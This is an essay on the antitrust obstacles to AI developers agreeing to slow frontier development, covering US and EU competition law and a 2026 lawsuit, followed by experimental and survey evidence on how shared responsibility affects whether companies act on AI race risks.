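Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Read literally, this would ban most business, since a baker who promises all of today's bread to one café can't sell it to another. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

American courts condemn some agreements *per se*, which means without hearing any justification. They usually do this when competitors fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, because such agreements harm buyers so often that judges see no point in examining each one. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that most American antitrust cases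 are decided under this rule.

The federal government, state attorneys general and injured customers can all sue under section 1. Customers who win get three times their losses. Suppose 20 million people pay for an AI subscription, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made it worth a dollar a month less for a year. Their loss is $240 million, so the companies owe $720 million, and the customers may collect all of it from one company.

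But section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territory, and the Supreme Court held that behaving alike was not enough to suggest a conspiracy. An agreement doesn't have to be written down, however. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose terms on rival cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that competitors who knowingly accept such an invitation can be conspirators even if they never discuss it with each other.

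### The engineers who thought competition was dangerous

The hardest precedent for AI developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society replied that price competition would lead engineers to submit low bids and then cut corners, resulting in dangerous buildings and bridges. This was in effect an argument about structural risk, since even honest engineers might cut corners if they were afraid of losing work.

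The Supreme Court called the engineers' argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges could not ask whether competition was good or bad for a particular trade. The Court did not find that the engineers were wrong about bridges. But cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people if companies make them badly, so an exception for dangerous products would have in effect repealed the law.

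The decision matters even if a court does not condemn a pause outright. Under the rule of reason, developers could argue that a pause helps competition in some way, but perhaps not that it prevents a catastrophe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already cited the case as a warning to AI companies that want to cooperate.

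Felstead also notes that a developer might distinguish the case because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the companies. The second point is weaker than it looks, because people who drive over a bridge haven't hired the engineer either. A better distinction is that the engineers' rule covered every project, however simple, whereas developers could limit a pause to models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. A judge might accept that distinction, but a company's lawyers couldn't guarantee it.

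### Research, standards and pace

The legal risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do:

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Rule of reason | Revealing prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common testing standards | Rule of reason | Writing the standard to keep a rival out |
| An agreed limit on the pace of improvement | Possibly condemned outright | Binding terms that cover all the leading companies |

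Developers already share some safety work. Several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about risks. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suspects that fear of regulators may have deterred them from testing unreleased models, though ordinary secrecy between rivals could also explain it. A federal statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, which considers its actual effects on competition, and can limit damages to the actual loss.

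This doesn't make everything called safety research lawful. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the big American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay them, and the companies settled. An article in ProMarket argues that even a recent alliance of large companies to share AI security information risks breaking section 1. That seems overcautious if the companies exchange only what they need to fix security weaknesses, since the antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

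Standards need more care because they can exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The steel makers said plastic conduit gave off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying and left them liable. AI developers would be safer with an open process in which small companies and outside experts also have votes. Agreeing on a testing method is also less risky than agreeing to withhold whatever fails the test, because an agreement to withhold starts to limit output.

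An agreement between developers on pace restrains competition directly. Felstead applies section 1 of the Sherman Act to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Pausing carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure. A contract between the companies carries a considerable risk that a court would condemn it outright. A shared auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Companies that pause because the law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

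Felstead suggests an analogy with sport for the shared auditor. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a league cannot exist unless its competitors agree on some rules, though it still ruled against the league. The analogy is strained because developers can sell AI models without agreeing on anything. They would do better to choose terms that leave as much competition as possible. For example, a rule that lets any company proceed once its safeguards are good enough would let companies compete on safeguards, unlike a fixed speed for everyone.

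Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work also make it look like a cartel. Developers need firm commitments, notice of one another's failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff would use each of these to prove that an agreement existed. Vague promises are safer in court, but their vagueness also gives rivals little reason to slow down. Signing an illegal contract would not solve this, because courts won't enforce one. A developer that broke it would owe the others nothing, so the contract could not supply the penalty needed to deter defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

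### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were lawful. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

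Both positions can be right, because they may concern different conversations. OpenAI needs no waiver to compare testing methods, but Anthropic would have good reason to want one before discussing limits on how fast each company improves its models.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued that the companies were already free to slow down. This is true of each company acting alone, and it is a good answer to any executive who blames antitrust law for their own company's speed, but it does not answer the complaint that the companies can't coordinate. Sacks's argument is stronger if the leading companies are in an assurance game, where one company's restraint could lead the others to slow down too without a contract.

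Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. But the two requests are compatible, because someone who thinks a dangerous race is under way could want both a law that binds everyone and permission to act before Congress passes it. The combination would be more suspicious if the companies worked hard for the exemption but did little to get the regulation passed.

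By October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration was accusing the leading companies of wanting a barrier against competitors. An exemption could become one if it let them agree on prices, hiring or whom to supply with computing power, but probably not if it covered only a limit on the most capable models. The waiver in Amodei's essay is much narrower than the exemption Law360 describes. The administration could test the companies' motives by offering the narrower waiver and seeing whether they accept it.

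### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a proposed class action in the federal court for northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) describes them as subscribers to the companies' chatbots, and Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places them in Florida and California. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an order for the companies to stop.

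Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other companies' replies as the acceptance. They also use the talk of a waiver against the companies, arguing that Amodei's remark shows the companies knew they were coordinating and that OpenAI's decision to go ahead shows intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

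*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because it shows that an open invitation followed by matching conduct can amount to a conspiracy. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work also helps them, depending on what the work was. Their main weakness is that the companies seem to have agreed on so little. Applauding a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than promising to delay a product. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported delays, but each could say it had its own safety reasons. Subscribers were also using better models in December than in September.

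No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December. Even if the companies win, they will have spent money defending what were mostly public statements about safety, and their lawyers will probably advise them to say less next time. The White House accord they signed later in September gives them little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make it legal.

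### Existing law, guidance or an act of Congress

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the choice to a group of antitrust experts. Some thought existing principles were enough. The most common answer was that developers need no exemption but would benefit from guidance, and very few experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another said that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from trading competition against safety at all, and that doing so would lead advocates of every other social cause to ask for the same. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw mistaken guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a mistaken exemption.

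Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room than the argument about a waiver suggests, because several existing procedures offer some protection. One is the business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. These letters can be slow, but in 2020 the government promised to answer requests about Covid-19 and public health within seven days. The department and the FTC also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them.

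*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) was already recommending guidance on safety agreements three years ago, provided that it did not help companies form cartels. The trouble with guidance is that it comes from only some of the people who can sue:

| Option | Protection from government lawsuits | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Some from federal agencies, none from the states | None, though a judge might find them persuasive |
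| Business review letter | From the Department of Justice, for the plan it describes | None |
| Wider research statute | The rule of reason instead of outright condemnation | The same, and actual instead of triple damages |
| Exemption | Full, within its terms | Full, within its terms |
| Law that requires a slowdown | Full, for companies that obey it | Full, for companies that obey it |

The plaintiffs in *Buist* could have sued even if the Department of Justice had sent the companies a favourable letter. Guidance is therefore probably enough for agreements on research and testing, where the companies would have a good defence anyway, but not for an agreement on the pace of development.

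Felstead thinks legislation is the cleanest solution, though it is unlikely to pass soon. Congress could extend the research statute, which now excludes agreements to restrict output, to cover fixed-term pauses that respond to a specific danger. Or it could copy the exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. An exemption can also include supervision. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under rules that kept officials involved in the meetings.

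In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao oppose an exemption from competition law and call the request for one a ruse. They propose instead a structure for the companies' safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. If officials or independent lawyers attend, the agenda excludes prices and product plans, and the minutes are published, the companies can learn a good deal from one another at little legal risk. But even well-structured talks cannot produce a binding limit on pace. The plan suits anyone who thinks elected governments should set that limit, but it provides no binding limit until they do.

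A law that requires all developers to slow down is better than an exemption that allows some of them to do so. Such a law also fits *Professional Engineers*, in which the Court left Congress, not competitors, to decide when competition has become too dangerous.

### European law

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes its first paragraph, which prohibits agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. The treaty's examples include agreements to limit technical development, which comes close to describing pacing. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had met to discuss the technology,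 and the Commission accepted much of this cooperation as legitimate.

Unlike American law, Article 101 explicitly allows exceptions, even for agreements that limit output. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

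The Dutch competition authority was stricter in 2013, when energy companies wanted to close five old coal power stations together. It did not count the cut in carbon dioxide as a benefit, because other companies could use the spare permits under the European emissions trading scheme. AI developers might face the same objection if rivals outside the agreement would take the lead. But they would find it easier to show that consumers benefit, since a catastrophe would harm their customers along with everyone else.

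European rules also favour joint research. Felstead points out that a 2023 regulation recognises that companies with complementary skills can bring better products to market sooner by working together. But it does not automatically protect competitors with more than a quarter of the market between them, or agreements whose purpose is to limit output. Nobody has yet tested Article 101 on an agreement to pace AI development. Developers could ask the Commission for informal guidance. They would have a better argument than under the Sherman Act, but they would need evidence that the agreement reduces the danger.

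### What a developer may do anyway

Antitrust law gives developers a reasonable excuse for not signing a private contract that caps the pace of AI, but not for failing to look for a lawful route. A company that says the law prevents an agreement can ask the Department of Justice about a specific plan, and its excuse is weaker if it never does. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would restrain them all, which the Supreme Court has protected since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* in 1961. Developers therefore still have a duty to organise, though for a limit on pace it is mainly a duty to seek legislation.

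A conditional commitment, in which a developer publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do, may be legally risky even if no rival accepts. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a conference call with analysts to signal how it would price if its only rival cooperated. The rival had not accepted, and the FTC treated the invitation alone as unfair competition. The developer's risk is somewhat similar, although its motive is far better. It can reduce the risk by addressing the offer to governments, as a statement of which rules it would support.

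A developer doesn't need permission to restrain itself when its restraint doesn't depend on anyone else. Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one, and Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. A developer can also hire an evaluator, publish what the evaluator finds, and delay a model that isn't ready. If its rivals notice and independently decide to do the same, they probably haven't broken any law.

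## Whether shared responsibility leads to action

A developer can legally slow down by itself, and a government can legally regulate its own companies, but each can see several others who could act instead. Economists and psychologists have tested what people do in that position, and two studies from 2026 examine whom experts hold responsible for AI risks and what large companies say about them.

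### When one selfish choice is enough

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money to let mice die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals, which the laboratory would normally have killed. In the baseline version, each person could either take the money or refuse it and save one mouse. In the main version, people decided in groups of eight, at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. People were significantly more likely to take the money when they decided in groups.

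A member's refusal saved the mice only if the other seven refused too. In an earlier experiment, which Falk and Szech published in *Science* in 2013, about 46 per cent of people who decided alone let a mouse die for 10 euros. If each of the other seven members has a 46 per cent chance of taking the money, the chance that all of them refuse is 1.3 per cent. A member who expected the others to behave like this would be right to think refusing was almost useless.

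Falk, Neuber and Szech asked participants how likely they thought their own choice was to decide the outcome, and found that these beliefs were a main cause of the results. A second experiment, with a charity instead of mice, showed the same pattern, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment. That is discouraging for AI developers, who have watched one another press ahead for years.

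But the same arithmetic can favour restraint. If each of the other seven is 95 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome rises to 70 per cent. With four others instead of seven, it is 81 per cent. A developer with only a few rivals, and good grounds for trusting them, can't easily dismiss its own choice as irrelevant.

### When someone else would do it

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the replacement argument in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). Participants could take an action that benefited them at someone else's expense. In some cases, no one else could take it if they refused. In others, another participant could, much as a customer whom one company turns away can go to its competitor.

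If no social norm classified the selfish action as immoral, people were more inclined to act selfishly when somebody else could otherwise do so. If there was such a norm, they did not use this excuse, and a possible replacement made no clear difference to what they did.

If this carries over to AI companies, the excuse should be weak for some kinds of conduct and strong for others. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to help a terrorist build a weapon, so few executives would defend doing so by saying that a rival's model would have helped anyway. No comparable norm limits how fast a company may improve its models. Executives say that a rival would go ahead if they slowed down, and many people find this reasonable.

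The finding also suggests that a public statement such as *Pacing the Frontier* could do some good even without penalties, by making reckless speed look disreputable. But a norm needs to be specific enough for people to notice when somebody breaks it. A rule that a company waits 60 days before using a new model to build the next one would be much easier to apply than a vague one such as "Don't race."

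### When each person could prevent the harm

Sharing a decision can make people more selfish even when any one of them could prevent the harm, so futility can't be the whole explanation. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people either to take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or to take $5 and give the stranger $5. Of the 19 people who decided alone, 5 chose the selfish option.

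In another version, two people shared the decision, and the stranger got only 1 dollar if both chose the selfish option. Either of them could guarantee the equal split by holding back. Yet 13 of 20 people (65 per cent) chose selfishly, compared with 26 per cent when one person decided alone. If 65 per cent of people choose selfishly, two people deciding independently would both do so 42 per cent of the time, so the stranger would do worse with two people deciding than with one. The samples were small, but the difference is large. People may have felt less responsible because the outcome would not have been theirs alone.

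Sharing responsibility is less harmful when only one person has to act. In the classic experiment reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk to one another over an intercom, then played a recording of a participant who seemed to be having a seizure. Among students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed that four others were listening.

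If there really had been five listeners, each with an independent 31 per cent chance of helping in time, the chance that at least one would have done so is 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, found something similar outside the laboratory, using security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

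If all five listeners had needed to act, the chance of success would have been about 0.3 per cent. AI developers face some tasks that one company can do alone and others that need nearly all the leading companies. One company can call a meeting, draft a common test or pay for research on verification, and it may not matter much if the others do nothing. Limiting the pace of development needs nearly all of them, as does preventing a disaster that any one careless company could cause. A small drop in each company's willingness to act reduces the chance of success most for these shared tasks.

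### From the laboratory to companies

Participants in these experiments usually decide once, anonymously, for small amounts of money, and without talking to one another. Frontier developers make similar decisions repeatedly and under their own names. Their executives can call one another, and could themselves be among the victims of a disaster. These conditions give developers a better chance of cooperating than the participants had.

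Other differences suggest that the laboratory results are too optimistic. A participant who refuses 10 euros gives up only a small sum, but a company that keeps refusing profitable opportunities may lose its investors and eventually its ability to refuse anything. Responsibility also spreads within companies, as well as between rivals. An engineer can point to a manager, the manager to the board, and the board to shareholders. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter's review of experiments, *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), found that groups tend to make more self-interested choices than individuals do.

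The experiments therefore help identify what affects behaviour, such as beliefs about others and shared norms, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to companies. Researchers can't randomly assign frontier developers different numbers of rivals, so the closest available evidence comes from experts' views on who ought to act and from companies' own statements.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

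Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, members see one another's answers and reasons without names attached, so they can change their minds without deferring to a famous colleague. This panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 members completed all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they knew about. Sixty-eight counted competitive dynamics, the survey's term for racing between developers or states, among their specialities.

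For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. For competitive dynamics, the panel's estimates were 16.6 per cent in the first case and about 7 per cent in the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first estimate, 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, reflects only variation among the experts, so it would not reveal a mistake that most of them shared.

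That is a big improvement even relative to the starting estimate. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by well over half, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by a little under half. The description of the second case was deliberately brief, so the experts had no common list of measures in mind. One expert wrote that the industry could do "very easy things" to cool the race, such as forming an insurance company that developers owned jointly and used to police one another, but was less sure about competition between countries.

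The experts then rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Since one rating covered obligation, capability and causal influence together, a 5 is not purely a moral judgment. The average ratings of four kinds of company for competitive dynamics appear in a companion study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*:

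| Kind of company | What it does | Responsibility for competitive dynamics (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developer | Builds models for many uses | 4.8 |
| Deployer | Uses AI in its work or products | 3.8 |
| Specialised developer | Builds AI for a particular industry or task | 3.7 |
| Infrastructure provider | Supplies computing power or data | 3.1 |

The experts largely agreed, since an average rating of 4.8 out of a maximum of 5 means that at least three-quarters of those who answered gave general-purpose developers the top score. The table omits governments and regulators, which the panel also rated highly for most risks, because the companion study covers only companies.

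Because the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, an expert could call both developers and governments primarily responsible without deciding which should go first or what either should do. One expert, commenting on fraud, rated governance bodies as only minimally responsible, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. On this view, regulators still have a duty to make others deal with the risk, so an expert who gave regulators a 5 might have agreed entirely about what they should do. Saeri and colleagues regard most disagreement about responsibility as a difference in values, which more data would not settle.

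The panel held developers and governments most responsible, but few of its members worked for either. Of the members who named their type of employer, nine worked for frontier AI companies, twelve for governments and 102 for universities. The survey is therefore good evidence that outside specialists agree about who should act, but not that developers and governments accept the job. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since people concerned about AI risk are more likely to answer long surveys about it.

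### What large companies say about the race

In the companion study, published in October 2026, Saeri and colleagues examined 539 annual reports, policies and other public documents from 200 companies. The sample included the 100 largest companies in the world by stock market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers used a language model to find and classify passages about AI risks, and had people check the results. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

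None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, and only one of the full sample of 200 did. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company that sells information and software to professionals, warned in a guide to responsible AI that some vendors may be "tempted to cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive. It was describing AI vendors in general and did not say that it was under pressure to take risks itself.

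The silence was not limited to the race, since 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks at all. Those that did acknowledge some were selective. Thirteen of the 100 were general-purpose developers, and they mentioned more risks than other companies, about eight each on average. But they did not favour the risks for which experts held them most responsible:

| Risk | Experts' rating of general-purpose developers' responsibility (out of 5) | Share of the 13 developers that acknowledged it |
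|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 4.9 | 31% |
| Misalignment | 4.9 | 15% |
| Competitive dynamics | 4.8 | 0% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 4.7 | 69% |
| Loss of privacy | 4.6 | 69% |
| Discrimination | 4.6 | 85% |

The experts rated these developers as highly responsible for almost everything, so the differences in the middle column are too small to explain much. Infrastructure providers are a better test because their ratings vary more. The experts rated their responsibility at 4.8 for environmental harm and only 2.4 for discrimination, yet 40 per cent of the largest providers acknowledged environmental harm and 48 per cent acknowledged discrimination. Across all four kinds of company, Saeri and colleagues found no apparent link between responsibility for a risk and willingness to mention it.

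Frontier developers are poorly represented in these figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the sample included only companies that were publicly listed at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have said a great deal about the race, so including them would probably have raised the figure above zero. The 13 general-purpose developers include Google and Meta, but also Apple, Samsung and China Mobile, which are not usually counted as frontier developers. The researchers collected nearly all the documents months before the public calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

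A company's documents also don't show everything its people know. Google was among the companies that did not acknowledge competitive dynamics, although in 2025 Google DeepMind's own safety plan had mentioned a potential race to the bottom. Lawyers write annual reports mainly to warn investors about threats to the company. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier study of American filings, which found that companies discussing AI risks wrote mostly about legal and competitive concerns. Presumably many were telling investors that they might fall behind, which is the fear that drives the race.

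Companies can acknowledge the risk without acting on it. Anthropic has described the race in detail and has continued to release some of the world's most capable models. A company that never mentions the race might still delay a dangerous product. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to make AI safer, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to reduce, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them would slow the race.

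### A lack of incentive, or waiting for others

The two studies fit more than one explanation of why so little happens. One is that everybody knows who should act, but those who should would lose by acting. MIT Sloan quotes Peter Slattery, who worked on both studies, as saying that those best placed to reduce AI risks are not the ones most likely to suffer from them, and that competition gives laboratories and governments "limited incentives to slow down". If so, a clearer division of responsibility would change little unless something else, such as a law, changed how much they lose by being careful.

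On the other reading, naming several responsible parties is part of the problem, because each can wait for the others to act. Saeri and colleagues call this danger an accountability sink, where many parties share responsibility and nobody ends up holding it. They note that several layers of protection can also make people safer, as in a nuclear plant, where one safeguard may work when another fails. But they fear that developers and governments could both weaken as safeguards at the same time. Competition tempts developers to press for lighter rules, and a government that agrees has less power to make them careful.

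The company study partly supports the incentive explanation. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their industry vulnerable to it. Among the 100 largest companies, each additional point on a five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance of acknowledgement. Responsibility had no such effect. Companies seem more willing to discuss risks to themselves than harm they might cause others. But this can't explain why they ignored competitive dynamics, because the experts judged the information industry extremely vulnerable to that risk, and none of the 18 information companies among the largest 100 mentioned it.

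Events since September fit the incentive explanation better. Anthropic and OpenAI shared responsibility for opening themselves to outside evaluators, and neither waited long for the other. Letting evaluators in required fairly little sacrifice and was good for a company's reputation. They have made much less progress on a common limit to the pace of development, which would require a large sacrifice. Responsibility is shared in both cases, so sharing alone can't explain the difference.

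But incentives are only part of the explanation. In the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, the selfish option paid one extra dollar whether a person decided alone or with someone else, yet people chose it far more often when they shared the decision. Something similar seems to be happening between the American government and the companies it could regulate. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the government to support tools for slowing down. David Sacks replied to calls for coordination by saying that companies were already free to slow down, and President Trump praised their self-policing. Each side can correctly point to something useful that the other ought to do.

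Incentives are probably the larger obstacle, and waiting for others makes companies more comfortable following them. A company that would lose a lot of money by slowing down, unlike one that would gain by acting, has a strong motive to look for somebody else who should go first, and the experts' ratings let it name a credible candidate. This motive also explains why the replacement argument is so persistent even though there are few leading companies and they could easily ask one another what they intend to do.

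The two explanations call for different remedies. If parties fail to act because restraint would put them at a disadvantage, somebody has to reduce that disadvantage or make carelessness less attractive. If they are waiting for one another, it helps to give each party its own task and a deadline. The investigators of the Tempe crash did part of this when they addressed separate recommendations to each body that could help. A statement that developers and governments share responsibility for the race sets no task or deadline for either.

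Public reporting could help with both. Saeri and colleagues point out that when Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent compared with similar European firms. The rule did not require any cuts, but it let investors and the public see each company's contribution and reward or punish the company for it. This made it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by pointing to a national total. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on AI risks according to their industry and role, and to say which measure addresses which risk. A useful report on competition from a frontier developer would include any safety test it shortened or skipped to release a model sooner.
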